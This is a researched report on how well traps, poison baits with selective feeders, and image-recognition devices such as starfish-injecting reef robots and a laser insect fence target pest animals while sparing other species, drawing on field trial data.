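*Evaluation of common trap types for capturing wild pigs* (Taylor, Buxton and Beasley, 2025) compared corral traps, drop traps and passive nets, using more than 850 captures by 31 professional trappers in the southeastern United States. It found no difference in the time spent per pig. *Wild Pig Management and the Science Behind Trapping* (Steele) reports that all three types caught at least 88% of the pigs trappers targeted. These professionals knew their traps, so a farmer with a new net may do worse.

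Lavelle, Snow and colleagues (2025) caught 435 pigs without remote triggers in a Hawaiian forest with no mobile coverage (*Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings*). Passive nets averaged 3.9 pigs per capture, compared with 2.2 for corral traps and 1.6 for box traps. Half of the corral captures were single pigs, compared with only 21% of the net captures. The team estimated that the population fell from 485 to 86 in about six months.

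A good net can therefore catch whole groups of pigs without anyone watching, but it can't exclude a deer or a dog. That didn't matter much in the Hawaiian forest, where pigs were the only hoofed animals inside the fence, but it could matter a great deal on a farm with deer, calves and working dogs.

The number of non-target animals a watcher saves is unknown. Gaskamp and colleagues say that animal-triggered traps are more likely to catch non-target animals, especially when baited with corn, but they give no counts of non-target catches for any of their three designs. The argument that remote confirmation prevents bycatch is sensible, but these trials didn't test it. PestSmart considers the risk from pig traps small and recommends simple mechanical precautions, such as a trigger that only a pig is likely to work and a steel post across the entrance to keep out cattle.

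### What the watching costs

Pigs visit traps mainly at night, so somebody has to be available then, possibly for weeks. Lewis and colleagues counted 644 nights on which a trap was ready, including 230 at traps that never caught anything. At 13 hours a night, that is about 8,400 hours, or 87 for each of the 96 pigs they removed. People don't have to watch a screen for all that time if the camera sends alerts, but the team did not record how many hours they spent watching. None of these trials measured how often a tired watcher missed a sounder or misread a picture.

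Lavelle and colleagues report that remote triggering takes a lot of time. It also fails without a signal. Texas A&M advises landowners that a camera-based trigger usually costs more than a physical trigger and needs mobile service. Kilgo and colleagues put the price of a user-operated trap at $4,600 to $8,800, before shipping and the phone plan.

A lost connection should at least be harmless to other animals, since a gate that never receives the command stays open. But a gate can also close because something interferes with its mechanism, and Lewis and colleagues had to allow for this in their records.

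### Traps that count the pigs themselves

Australian developers are now trying to automate the watcher's job. The Intelli-cam, a prototype from New South Wales, uses a heat and motion sensor to turn on a camera, and a program inside the camera identifies and counts the pigs. When the count reaches a number a person set in advance, the device signals PigIT, a wireless mechanism that closes the gate. Intersect Australia's *How AI is Revolutionising Pest Animal Control in NSW* reports that trials began in July 2025 and that the system caught pigs automatically. Intersect Australia, which helped build the system, gives no figures for pigs caught, miscounts or wrong closures.

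Counting pigs is harder than recognising one. Suppose ten pigs are in the pen and the program detects each of them in 95% of pictures, independently. It will detect all ten in the same picture only about 60% of the time. Taking more pictures gives it more chances to reach ten, but also more chances to count a pig twice and close the gate too early. Setting the gate to close at nine pigs would make it close sooner but might leave a pig outside.

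A count also misses things a person watching would notice. Ten pigs may be eight from one sounder and two from another. A rule that closes the gate at ten pigs will also close it on ten pigs and a dog, unless the developers add a second rule. James Cook University's *Developing a proof of concept AI for the identification and counting*, a 2023–2024 project, aimed to close the door once the majority of the pigs had entered. That would be a poor rule for catching whole sounders, because it could leave several pigs outside to learn from what happened.

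In a South Australian system, software called eVorta identifies pigs in pictures from mobile-connected cameras and estimates the size and make-up of the group, according to Landscape South Australia's *How smart tech is reshaping feral pest control across SA’s landscapes*. The remotely activated trap can then stay unarmed until the whole group is present. People no longer have to sort the pictures, but apparently they still decide whether to trap.

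Even with the Intelli-cam, a person chooses the site and the number, feeds the pigs for weeks and comes to shoot them. The program controls only whether the gate shuts, and if it traps the wrong animal, someone can release that animal from the pen. It can therefore use a lower threshold than a trap that kills, as long as somebody comes soon. The Intelli-cam sends an email each time the gate closes, and a deer trapped at dusk may have to wait until someone reads it.

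## Can poison be delivered to feral pigs and nothing else?

Anyone who poisons feral pigs has to protect other animals beforehand, because nobody can take back poison that an animal has eaten. With a pig trap, a farmer can release a deer that gets caught.

To poison feral pigs and nothing else, developers can choose a poison to which pigs are unusually sensitive, put it in a feeder that only a pig is strong enough to open, or add sensors that unlock the feeder only for a pig. Most of the evidence concerns sodium nitrite and warfarin, delivered in feeders with heavy or magnetic lids.

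### How sodium nitrite kills

Sodium nitrite is a salt used to cure bacon. In the blood, it changes the iron in haemoglobin, producing methaemoglobin, which cannot carry oxygen. A mammal can die once methaemoglobin makes up more than about 70% of its haemoglobin.

An enzyme in red blood cells turns methaemoglobin back into haemoglobin. Pigs have little of this enzyme, so methaemoglobin builds up faster than their bodies can convert it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* cites a pen test in which 53 of 56 captive wild pigs died within three hours of eating nitrite bait.

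Kurt VerCauteren, who leads the US Department of Agriculture's work on the poison, says in Undark's *How to Poison a Feral Pig?* (2021) that the pigs grow lethargic, lie down and go to sleep. But *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* lists vomiting, laboured breathing and convulsions lasting less than half an hour.

Later tests showed that deer, raccoons and small birds are also sensitive to nitrite, according to Snow, Wishart and colleagues (2021) in *Efficacy and risks from a modified sodium nitrite toxic bait*, so it is not the ideal pig poison that the low enzyme level made it seem. USDA APHIS's *2022 Supplement to the Environmental Assessment*, prepared for a field trial, adds dogs and some livestock. Other animals therefore have far less protection from nitrite than kangaroos, which tolerate 1080, have from a Felixer.

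Small animals are also at risk because very little bait can kill them. VerCauteren says it takes a handful of bait to kill a pig but only a piece the size of a grain of rice to kill a small bird. Tests on starlings support this. In *Toxicity of sodium nitrite-based vertebrate pesticides for European starlings (Sturnus vulgaris)*, Werner, DeLiberto and colleagues (2021) recorded deaths at doses as low as 120 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a junco, an American songbird of about 20 grams, is equally sensitive, 2.4 milligrams could kill it. Even the weaker of the two baits tested on pigs contains that much in a crumb of about 50 milligrams.

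Nitrite is much safer for scavengers. In rats, sheep, dogs and horses, half of it disappears from the blood plasma in about 30 to 60 minutes. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *International Partnership Focuses on Innovative New Tool to Reduce Feral Swine Damage* says that pigs break down most of the poison before they die, so their carcasses are safe for coyotes and vultures.

### A bait that pigs will eat and a lid they can lift

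The nitrite bait, HOGGONE, comes from the Australian company Animal Control Technologies. Nitrite smells strong and tastes salty, which is a problem because pigs are wary eaters. When VerCauteren's team mixed an early version with corn, a colleague with a sensitive nose recoiled from the bucket.

The manufacturer coats the nitrite crystals with a polymer that dissolves in the pig's stomach, a process called micro-encapsulation. Water would dissolve the coating too early, so the bait is a water-free peanut paste. *Bait Preference of Free-Ranging Feral Swine for Delivery of a Novel Toxicant* reports that, in a test of non-toxic versions at 88 Texas sites, pigs avoided plain peanut paste at first but later accepted it. The manufacturer also colours the bait black to make it less attractive to other animals.

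The feeder is a pair of troughs with hinged lids. Magnets hold the lids shut with a force equivalent to about 13 kilograms. The lids are light, so once a large pig breaks the magnetic seal, smaller pigs can lift them, and a dozen or more pigs can feed together.

USDA APHIS reports that a lid held shut by magnets with 13.6 kilograms of force kept out raccoons but let in only 75% of pigs. Weaker magnets would admit more of both, just as lowering a classifier's confidence threshold produces more correct detections and more false ones. In another design, doors weighing about 8 kilograms reduced feeding by 66%.

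Pigs have to learn to use the feeder, which takes about ten days. Staff put corn on the ground for five nights, then introduce the feeder with its lids propped open, lower the lids, and finally close them over non-toxic bait. They load the poison only after these steps, usually for one night. They check camera pictures every day to decide when the pigs are ready.

### The birds of north Texas

The first full American field trial, in north Texas in early 2018, killed 109 pigs. About 66% of the 38 pigs wearing transmitters died within one or two nights. Undark reports that researchers also found more than 170 dead birds and eight dead raccoons. Pigs therefore made up at most about 38% of the animals known to have died.

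The department said publicly, in Pork Business' *APHIS Tests Bait Stations for Feral Swine*, that no other species had taken bait from inside the feeders. That may well have been true, but the pigs dropped an average of 1.05 kilograms of bait at each site, and other animals ate it off the ground. Visits by birds and other mammals fell by an average of 70% after the poisoning.

The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the bait and how they delivered it. They cut the nitrite concentration from 10% to 5%, doubled the coating so that pigs would reject less bait, and ground the grain more finely to make it less attractive to birds. They pressed the bait into trays so that pigs could not scoop it out, and loaded 7.5 kilograms per feeder instead of 20. They also shortened the corn feeding and moved the feeders at least 10 metres from where the corn had been.

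| Trial | Nitrite in bait | Bait sites | Pigs found dead | Other animals found dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, early 2018 | 10% | 14 | 109 | More than 170 birds, 8 raccoons |
| Queensland, December 2018 | 5% | 14 | 68 | 3 ravens |
| Alabama, August 2019 | 5% | 5 | 53 | 2 opossums |
| Texas, March 2020 | 5% | 5 | 40 | 35 small birds |
| Texas, July 2020 | 5% | 10 | 139 | 2 mice |

The new bait still worked well on pigs. Snow and colleagues estimated that one night of poisoning removed 76% to 90% of the pigs visiting the sites in the three trials from December 2018 to March 2020. In Queensland, they collected and weighed the spilled bait, which averaged 55.5 grams per site, a 19-fold reduction.

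But bird deaths fell much less than that figure suggests. The concentration of nitrite in the bait had also been halved, so the amount on the ground had fallen about 38-fold. Yet the March 2020 trial in Texas killed seven birds per site, compared with about 12 in 2018. The comparison is rough, because the spillage figure comes from Queensland and the number of birds in the area may have changed. Still, 55 grams of bait contains more than 1,000 crumbs large enough to kill a junco, so even a small spill can poison a flock.

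Snow and colleagues detected no effect on local bird populations. For juncos, however, they estimated that visits fell by about 73%, with a margin of error from a 98% fall to a nearly fourfold rise. That range is too wide to rule out a serious local effect.

### A dancing snake and the wrong season

The birds fed around dawn, after most of the pigs had eaten, so the team looked for a way to keep the birds away until staff arrived to clean up. Snow, Halseth and colleagues (2021), in *Deterring non-target birds from toxic bait sites for wild pigs*, tried four methods on piles of bird seed in Colorado.

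- An inflatable snake that thrashed about continuously reduced bird visits by 96%.
- A metal grate over the seed reduced them by 86%. But the sticky pig bait clung to the top of the grate, and captive pigs would not step on it.
- An inflatable scarecrow that popped up every 18 minutes reduced them by 35%.
- A grape-scented chemical repellent made no difference.

The team then took the snakes to Texas in July 2020 and placed them at five of the ten poisoned sites, set to start an hour before first light. No bird visited those five sites while the snakes were running, and searchers found no dead birds.

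They found no dead birds at the five sites without snakes either. Juncos had died in March, but there were none at the sites in July, so the trial could not show that the device prevents bird deaths, though it does suggest that choosing the right season can. The snakes may also have protected some pigs from the poison, since pig visits fell by 83% at the sites with snakes and by 99.7% at the others, but five sites of each kind are too few to be sure.

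A larger summer trial in Texas in 2021 also ended with no known deaths of other animals. USDA APHIS planned a winter repeat for early 2023, when migrating birds would be present. Australia has allowed HOGGONE since 2019. According to Texas A&M's *Chemical Control*, the US Environmental Protection Agency has not approved it, and nobody has yet solved the problem of bait crumbs.

The searches probably missed some deaths, especially of rodents, which are hard to find and too small for a camera five metres away to record reliably. To protect cattle, the researchers put barbed-wire fences around feeders on grazing land, which was sensible because an earlier nitrite bait had killed a cow.

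### Warfarin kills over a week

Warfarin is a blood-thinning drug that has also been used as a rat poison for decades. It stops the liver from recycling vitamin K, which the body needs to make several clotting proteins. The proteins already in the blood last for some days, so a pig feels well and has no reason to avoid the bait until it begins to bleed internally. Vitamin K1 is an antidote, so a vet may be able to save a poisoned dog if the owner notices in time.

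The pig bait, sold as Kaput, contains 0.005% warfarin, a fifth of the usual strength in rat bait. In an earlier pen study, every pig that ate bait of this strength for five days in a row died within eight days. Other research found a time to death of 7.5 to 9.5 days after the first meal.

Warfarin is more selective than nitrite. *Field evaluation of low-dose warfarin baits to control wild pigs* (Poché, Poché and colleagues, 2018) gives a single-dose LD50 of 3 milligrams per kilogram for pigs and 50 for dogs. At those figures, a 50-kilogram pig would reach its LD50 by eating 3 kilograms of bait, while a 10-kilogram dog would have to eat 10 kilograms. This comparison somewhat understates the risk to dogs, because warfarin is more dangerous in repeated small doses, which is how the bait kills pigs.

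The welfare evidence is mixed. Hunting groups and meat processors opposed to Kaput described pigs bleeding from the eyes and nose. James Beasley, an ecologist at the University of Georgia who tested the bait independently, told Undark that he rarely saw external bleeding, although many pigs vomited shortly before death. Either way, pigs that eat Kaput are poisoned for a week rather than three hours.

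### The warfarin trial in Texas

In 2015, Poché and colleagues set out 30 feeders in each of three areas of about 8 square kilometres in north Texas. For about four weeks, they supplied one area with bait containing 0.005% warfarin and another with bait containing 0.01%. They supplied the third with non-toxic bait.

All 14 tagged pigs in the weaker-bait area died of the poison, but only 8 of 15 died where the bait was twice as strong. The researchers suggest that the rougher ground there made it harder to place feeders well, that some pigs fled, and that the stronger bait tasted worse. Feeding still fell by about 96% in the stronger-bait area, almost as much as in the other. Since nearly half of the tagged pigs there survived, a drop in feeding is not a reliable measure of deaths.

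According to the paper's abstract, 35 pigs died of warfarin in the two poisoned areas, but its detailed results list only 28. The other seven were two pigs shot by hunters and five pigs from the unpoisoned area, four of which drowned and one of which was hit by a vehicle.

In 97 searches, the team found no other animal killed by warfarin. However, cameras recorded raccoons opening the feeder doors six times in 35 visits during the poisoning, even though the doors had 4.5-kilogram weights. The team reported that no raccoon showed signs of having eaten bait, but such signs would be visible only in a carcass, and searchers could easily miss a raccoon that died in its den a week later. Later feeders have doors of about 7.7 kilograms, close to the weight that discouraged pigs in the other design.

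The researchers all worked for Genesis Laboratories, whose founder, Richard Poché, also owns the company that makes Kaput. Beasley's independent pen tests confirmed that the bait kills pigs, but the wild pigs that came to his feeders showed no interest in it. But Texas A&M reports that an evaluation commissioned by the Texas legislature found the bait useful when people follow the instructions. Texas now allows licensed applicators to buy it.

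### Eating a pig that ate warfarin

Warfarin remains in the carcass, unlike most of the nitrite. Poché and colleagues found an average of 3.69 milligrams of warfarin per kilogram of liver in pigs from the weaker-bait area, and a maximum of 8.06 in a pig from the stronger-bait area. A 10-kilogram dog would have to eat 62 kilograms of the most contaminated liver to reach its single-dose LD50.

Vultures and crows were the main scavengers, and warfarin is much less toxic to birds. In a laboratory study cited in the paper, ferrets and magpies ate prairie dogs killed with bait ten times as strong as Kaput and suffered no apparent harm.

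The carcasses lasted two to eight days in one area and 12 to 21 days in the other. The researchers consider repeated exposure unlikely because scavengers cleared the carcasses within days, but that was true only in the first area. In the second, a coyote or a farm dog could return to the same carcass many times. The trial ran only in spring and early summer, and carcasses would presumably last longer in winter.

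People may eat the pigs too, so the bait contains a dye that turns the fat blue. The paper calculates that a person would need to eat more than 2 kilograms of liver a day to match the 20 milligrams of the drug that some patients take. Most take only a few milligrams, though, and a 250-gram portion of the most contaminated liver would contain about 2 milligrams. One meal would probably not hurt a healthy adult, but it would be a bad idea for someone already taking the drug.

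### Why bears need a different lock

A lid that excludes animals by strength cannot keep out one stronger than a pig. *Field Evaluation of a Commercial Feeder to Control Wild Pigs* tested a feeder called the HogStopper with its doors open for three weeks and then closed for three. Once the doors were closed, pigs visited eight of the ten feeders but fed from only one, while Louisiana black bears got in.

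State wildlife agencies in the southeastern United States have set up a programme to test whether poison feeders keep bears out. Gassett reports in *Bear-Resistant Container and Toxicant Delivery Device Testing Finishes Trial Phase* that the camera system for the tests worked well enough to recommend testing the feeders themselves. The Texas warfarin study reported no bears at its feeders, so its results are not evidence that the feeders keep bears out.

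VerCauteren's team therefore worked on a nitrite feeder that uses sound and images to identify feral pigs before it unlocks. The company ISTI developed a recognition system of this kind with funding from the agriculture department. *Intelligent Dual Sensory Species-Specific Recognition Trigger System* (2021), a US patent application, describes how such a system works.

1. Movement near the feeder wakes the system, and a microphone starts recording.
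2. A program divides the sound into overlapping one-second pieces and checks each for the calls of the target species. It keeps the results from roughly the last ten seconds.
3. When some of the pieces match, a camera starts storing pictures. When enough match, a second program classifies the moving objects in those pictures.
4. If enough pictures contain a target, the feeder unlocks.

Checking both sound and images guards against misidentification better than the Multi-trap's repeated pictures, because a bear that looks like a pig on camera is unlikely to sound like one too. But requiring both checks also means missing more pigs. If each check independently recognises 90% of pigs, only 81% pass both.

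The design can fail when different species feed together. The system counts a picture as containing a pig if it classifies any moving object in it as one, so a raccoon standing beside a pig does not stop the feeder from unlocking. The camera also stops taking pictures once the feeder unlocks, so it cannot detect a bear that arrives a minute later.

Undark reports that in pen tests with sodium nitrite, the smart feeder killed as many pigs as earlier versions, and takes this as a sign that the right animals were getting in. The result shows that the system recognises pigs, but not how often it would open for a bear. The accuracy curves in the patent application, which cover sound and vision separately, do not show this either. The field trials with nitrite used magnetic lids instead, and VerCauteren expected to use the more expensive smart version only where pigs and bears live together.

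Related devices have had early problems. In an Arkansas test of a feeder with image recognition, The Wildlife Society reports, the program mistook a bent-over researcher for a deer and apparently mistook a dog for a bear. Neither mistake would have opened a feeder meant only for pigs, but the researcher worried about using such a program with poison. *The Sentinel Bait Station* describes a dispenser that recognises wild dogs and their relatives before it offers a bait. In a field test, it offered 19 non-toxic baits, and animals took seven. If the baits were poisonous, one that a dog left behind could be available to the next animal.

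### What each kind of feeder lets through

| Animal | Heavy or magnetic lid | Lock with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | Can force it open | Should stay locked |
| Raccoon alone | Kept out at 13.6 kg, not at 4.5 kg | Should stay locked |
| Raccoon beside a pig | May feed once the pig opens the lid | May feed once the lock opens |
| Small pig alone | Often too weak to get in | Can get in if the lid is light |
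| Bird eating crumbs | Not protected | Not protected |
| Scavenger at a carcass | Not protected | Not protected |

A classifier is therefore worth its cost mainly where there are bears. It would not have saved the birds in Texas, which died from crumbs dropped by pigs, because even a classifier that made no mistakes would have unlocked the feeder for those pigs.

People can protect the birds better than the lock can. They can poison in summer, bury the crumbs before dawn, or put no poison in any feeder where the cameras have shown flocks of juncos. In the trials up to March 2020, Snow and colleagues deliberately did not consider other animals when choosing sites, in order to imitate ordinary use. Staff were already looking at the pictures every day to see whether the pigs were ready, so looking for birds as well would have added little work.

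## How well do underwater robots find and kill starfish and lionfish?

Injecting poison into an animal leaves no crumbs for other animals to eat, which was the problem with the pig feeders. Divers on Australia's Great Barrier Reef kill crown-of-thorns starfish this way, and in 2015 engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built a robot, COTSbot, to do the same without a diver. COTSbot has injected starfish on the reef. The official culling programme has adopted image recognition to find starfish but still relies on divers to kill them.

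### Why divers inject starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef and eats coral. ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that one starfish per hectare does little damage, while 15 are more than the coral can sustain. Outbreaks can far exceed that density, and QUT (2015) attributes about 40% of the reef's total loss of coral cover to the species. Researchers still debate what causes outbreaks. Fertiliser washing off farms may feed the larvae, or people may have overfished the starfish's predators. Culling seems to help, since research reported in Scimex's *The benefits of crown-of-thorns starfish control on the Great Barrier Reef* found that years of it had protected coral.

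Until 2014, divers had to inject each starfish ten or more times. Researchers at James Cook University then found that one injection of bile salts was enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* explains that this made a robot feasible because it would not have to keep track of which starfish it had injected and return to each one nine more times.

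Even with the old method, divers could kill about 120 starfish an hour. In 2025–26 they averaged only 3.7 an hour, killing 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater, according to the Reef Authority, which manages the marine park. Divers must spend nearly all of that time searching, so a robot that injects quickly saves little time unless it is also good at finding starfish.

### A COTSbot dive

COTSbot is a torpedo-shaped robot, 1.35 metres long and weighing about 30 kilograms. It can search for up to eight hours and carries two litres of poison, enough for 200 injections. ASME and Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017) describe how it works.

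1. The robot moves in straight lines over a set area, about 1.1 metres above the coral. A forward-facing camera helps it navigate, and a pair of downward-facing cameras looks for starfish.
2. A computer on board checks more than seven pictures a second.
3. When the program detects a starfish, the robot drops closer, because its injection arm reaches only 0.9 metres.
4. The arm jabs the starfish, injects the bile salts and retracts, and the robot climbs back to its cruising height. The whole manoeuvre takes about five seconds.

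The robot can't cruise at 0.9 metres because it would risk hitting the coral. Its cameras can't tell a starfish from the coral around it at heights much above 1.1 metres. Some starfish sit so deep in the coral that the robot should leave them alone, since a diver would have to free the needle if it got stuck.

### What does 99% accuracy mean?

An early version of the detector looked for spiky texture and was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. The team then trained a new program on thousands of pictures, many from cameras worn by divers. ASME reports an accuracy of 99% for COTSbot, and QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives 99.4% for detecting starfish. Neither source describes how accuracy was tested.

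The team's published test took place in a laboratory. Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, used a robotic arm to move a camera over life-size pictures of starfish at various speeds and heights. The pictures showed real reefs, but the test didn't reproduce currents, murky water or changing light.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a robot detects starfish. If one picture in 100 contains a starfish, a program that never detects any is right 99% of the time. A reef manager would need to know how often the robot fires and its precision, which is the share of its detections that are correct.

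The reef trials don't supply figures for how well the robot found and killed starfish. QUT planned for a person to verify every identification before the robot could inject. Vision Systems Design reports that for much of the trials, a cable linked the robot to a boat so that researchers could see through its cameras and approve each injection. Once satisfied, they let it work autonomously while they monitored it. ASME mentions several hundred runs, at about 20 a day, and says the robot injected "many starfish".

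None of these accounts includes the number of starfish the robot killed, with or without approval, or how often it injected something else. The trials are decent evidence that a robot can find and inject a starfish without a person's approval, but they don't show how reliably it does so.

### Why doubtful pictures go to a person

If the program can't identify an object with enough confidence, the robot photographs it for a person to check later, and the team uses that person's answer to improve the program. Feras Dayoub, who designed the detector, told Vision Systems Design that the goal was to avoid any false positives.

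The threshold for injecting can be high because missing a starfish does little harm. QUT intended the robots to kill most of the starfish in an area and divers to deal with the rest a few days later.

The robot has moved on by the time anyone sees the photograph of a possible starfish, so no human decides whether to kill that object. The person's answer affects only how later versions of the program treat similar objects.

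Surveys should use a lower threshold, because a person checks the detections. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021), a set of labelled pictures from Australia's national science agency, prioritizes finding every visible starfish.

### What became of the robots

Scientific American's *A Starfish-Killing, Artificially Intelligent Robot Is Set to Patrol the Great Barrier* predicted that COTSbot would start protecting the reef within months. Instead, QUT and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation won a Google competition in 2016 and used the support to develop a successor, RangerBot. RangerBot navigates by camera and doesn't need the acoustic sensors that had cost about $35,000 per robot. The team hoped to build it for $5,000 to $10,000, about an eighth of COTSbot's cost.

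When RangerBot was launched in August 2018, QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) described it as ready to be tested on the reef. That year, the team also adapted it to spread coral larvae over damaged reefs. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* now presents it as a general tool for pest control, surveys, water testing and reef restoration.

QUT aimed to have more than 200 RangerBots in use by 2025 and said they could survey 320 hectares a day, or 1.6 hectares each. Divers killed an average of 4.9 starfish per hectare in 2025–26. At that density, a robot that found and killed every starfish would kill about eight a day. Divers kill that many in just over two hours. This comparison is rough, partly because divers may have covered the same hectare more than once. But it suggests that RangerBots would have to be cheap to run as well as to buy, and people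 would still have to launch and recover them.

At QUT's rate, a fleet of 200 robots would nevertheless need only about six weeks to survey the 13,210 hectares where divers culled starfish in 2025–26. The robots could also work at night, when starfish come out to feed.

The culling programme currently relies on dive teams, who cull by hand and have killed over 1.4 million starfish since 2012, according to Reef Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program* (2025). *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) mentions automated culling only as something the new camera system might help people test in future.

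### A towed camera that guides divers

Before divers start culling, surveyors must find which parts of a reef have starfish. They usually use the manta tow, in which a boat pulls a snorkeller along the reef for two minutes at a time to count starfish. One starfish per tow is typically enough to send in divers. Manta tows typically detect only about 5% of the starfish that other diver surveys find, according to research cited by Bainbridge and colleagues.

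Their system replaces the snorkeller with a sled about a metre long, which a boat tows three to five metres above the bottom. Its cameras take three or four pictures a second, and a computer on the sled checks each one for starfish and for the white scars they leave on coral. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector of this kind, also built to assist experts during surveys.

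Detections appear on a tablet in the boat, where a person can zoom in and confirm or reject them. The crew can then check the spot by snorkelling or call in divers. Someone usually reviews the detections again on a laptop that evening, because small pictures are hard to study on a moving boat.

Bainbridge and colleagues tested the detector on 1,499 pictures not used to train it. Its best F1 score was 87%, compared with 64% for an earlier version trained on pictures from other cameras. When the program followed each starfish from one picture to the next, it found about 92% of them, with a precision of 93%. But that test had only 61 starfish, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 96%.

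The detector's precision would probably be much lower on an ordinary survey. About 61% of the test pictures contained a starfish, but the team labelled starfish in only about 1.1% of the 640,135 pictures from its trips. If false detections were as common in all those pictures as in the test, only about one detection in eight would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because the team selected pictures that contained starfish or scars, and emptier scenes may cause fewer mistakes. Even so, a robot that injected everything the detector flagged could waste a lot of poison.

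The 92% also covers only starfish that people could see in the pictures. Starfish hide during the day, and cameras and snorkellers can't count those under coral. Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* describes a trial in which divers on underwater scooters found 125 starfish but 202 feeding scars, so scars can reveal starfish that nobody sees.

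Scars are much harder to recognise, because bleaching, disease and coral-eating snails also leave white patches. The scar detector's F1 score was only 40%, and it produced so many false detections that control teams found them distracting. The developers added a filter to hide low-scoring detections, and they advise treating the result as "none", "some" or "many" rather than as a count.

The developers delivered three of these systems to the Reef Authority in July 2025, but the systems have not replaced the snorkeller so far. The programme carried out 18,417 manta tows in 2025–26, slightly more than the year before.

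### Lionfish and the person with the button

Lionfish come from the Indo-Pacific and have spread through the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, where they have no natural predators. Colin Angle, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, told Fortune (2017) that divers with spears control lionfish fairly well on the reefs they visit, but those reefs are a very small part of the ocean. He and his wife Erika founded a non-profit, Robots in Service of the Environment, to catch lionfish at greater depths.

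The Guardian, a robot that catches lionfish, has cameras, lights and two electric paddles. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Latest weapon against lionfish* (2019), a person in a boat steers it towards a lionfish using a laptop and presses a button to deliver a 20-volt shock. The robot then sucks the stunned fish into a chamber of water and brings it to the surface. A person therefore identifies and selects every fish.

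| | 2017 announcement | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 400 feet (about 120 m) | 1,000 feet (about 300 m) |
| Fish per dive | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
| Cost of the robot | Under $1,000 (design target) | About $1,000 |

The 2017 figures, from Robots in Service of the Environment's *RSE Unveils Guardian LF1 Undersea Robot and Launches Kickstarter Campaign* (2017), describe what the robot was designed to do, not what it caught. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the robot submarine that acts as a lionfish terminator* reports the makers' claim that an operator could catch $1,500 to $2,000 worth of lionfish on a good day. Even at $20 a fish, that would take 75 to 100 fish, or four or five full chambers. An average over many ordinary days would be more useful, since the operator has to find and pursue each fish.

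The shock only stuns fish, so an operator who catches the wrong one may be able to release it, although a fish brought up quickly from 120 metres might not survive the pressure change.

### What the water changes

Radio signals travel very poorly through seawater, so live video from a robot usually requires a cable. COTSbot had one during its supervised trials, and the towed sled sends its pictures up 50 metres of copper cable. A cable keeps the robot close to a boat and could snag on coral. QUT promotes RangerBot as needing neither a cable nor a human in the loop. These two features are connected, because without a cable nobody can watch live video and approve each injection.

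Recognition is harder too, because colours change with depth, visibility varies from day to day, and starfish blend in with the coral they eat. Bainbridge and colleagues found that their detector rarely missed a whole starfish but often mistook sponges and corals for partly hidden ones, because a few visible arms look much like other things on a reef.

Mistakes underwater probably do less harm than they would on land. The detector's false targets are usually sponges and corals, whereas a device that targets cats on land could hit a similar-looking threatened animal, such as a Tasmanian devil. IEEE Spectrum describes the poison used on crown-of-thorns starfish as harmless to everything else on the reef. If that is right, the main consequence of a wrong injection is a little wasted poison or a stuck needle. Whether the starfish's death matters morally is a separate question.

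Starfish are also slow, which gives people time to decide even without a live connection. A robot could map suspected starfish on one dive, let a person check the pictures that evening, and return the next day to inject only the ones the person approved. It would have to find the same starfish again, though, and they may have moved overnight to feed.

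## Can a machine identify a flying insect and kill it with light?

A mosquito, unlike a starfish, can cross a laser's field of fire before a person has time to check its picture. The best-documented insect laser, the Photonic Fence, therefore identifies and shoots each insect without waiting for human approval.

Intellectual Ventures Laboratory, in Washington State, started the photonic fence project in 2007, according to *Photonic fence for pest control 'now practical'* (2016). Its original targets were the mosquitoes that carry malaria. By 2016, the developers were calling the fence ready for field use, but TechXLab's *Photonic Fence* describes it as a prototype and lists the company Photonic Sentry as its provider.

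### How the fence works

*An optical system to detect, surveil, and kill flying insect vectors* (Patt, Makagon and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest version so far. The fence is the space between two towers 30 metres apart, and it is 3 metres high and 30 centimetres thick.

1. Infrared lamps on each tower light up a reflector on the other, so an insect flying between them appears as a dark silhouette.
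2. A pair of cameras locates the insect in three dimensions. If its size and speed are within a set range, the system examines it more closely.
3. A fast-moving mirror keeps the insect in view of a camera that takes 1,500 pictures a second. A program compares its size, speed and other features with a database of target species.
4. If the insect matches, a 25-watt laser fires at it for 25 milliseconds.

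An earlier version completed the whole sequence in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Optica's *Bug-zapping lasers could add new weapon to our insect-fighting arsenal* (2016).

The laser has to stay on the insect throughout the pulse. In early tests reported in *Optical tracking and laser-induced mortality of insects during flight* (Keller, Norton and colleagues, 2020), a mosquito's survival depended almost entirely on how well the system kept it centred. The team then improved the tracking until the average error was under half a millimetre.

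### What a wingbeat reveals

When an insect flaps its wings in a beam of light, the light it reflects brightens and dims with each beat. Small insects generally have to beat their wings faster than large ones to stay in the air. Popular Science's *Identifying Insects By The Music Of Their Wings* gives 400 to 800 beats a second for mosquitoes and about 200 for bees.

Male mosquitoes usually beat their wings faster than females. Only females bite, so the developers considered sparing the males to save power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Laser Bug Zapper Inches To Market*.

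However, unrelated insects can beat their wings at similar rates. The fence needs five wingbeats to identify an insect, which takes about 27 milliseconds for the Asian citrus psyllid, a sap-sucking insect that spreads a fatal disease of citrus trees. That is about 185 beats a second, close to the rate for bees. A program that measured only frequency could easily confuse the two, even though the psyllid is just 3 millimetres long.

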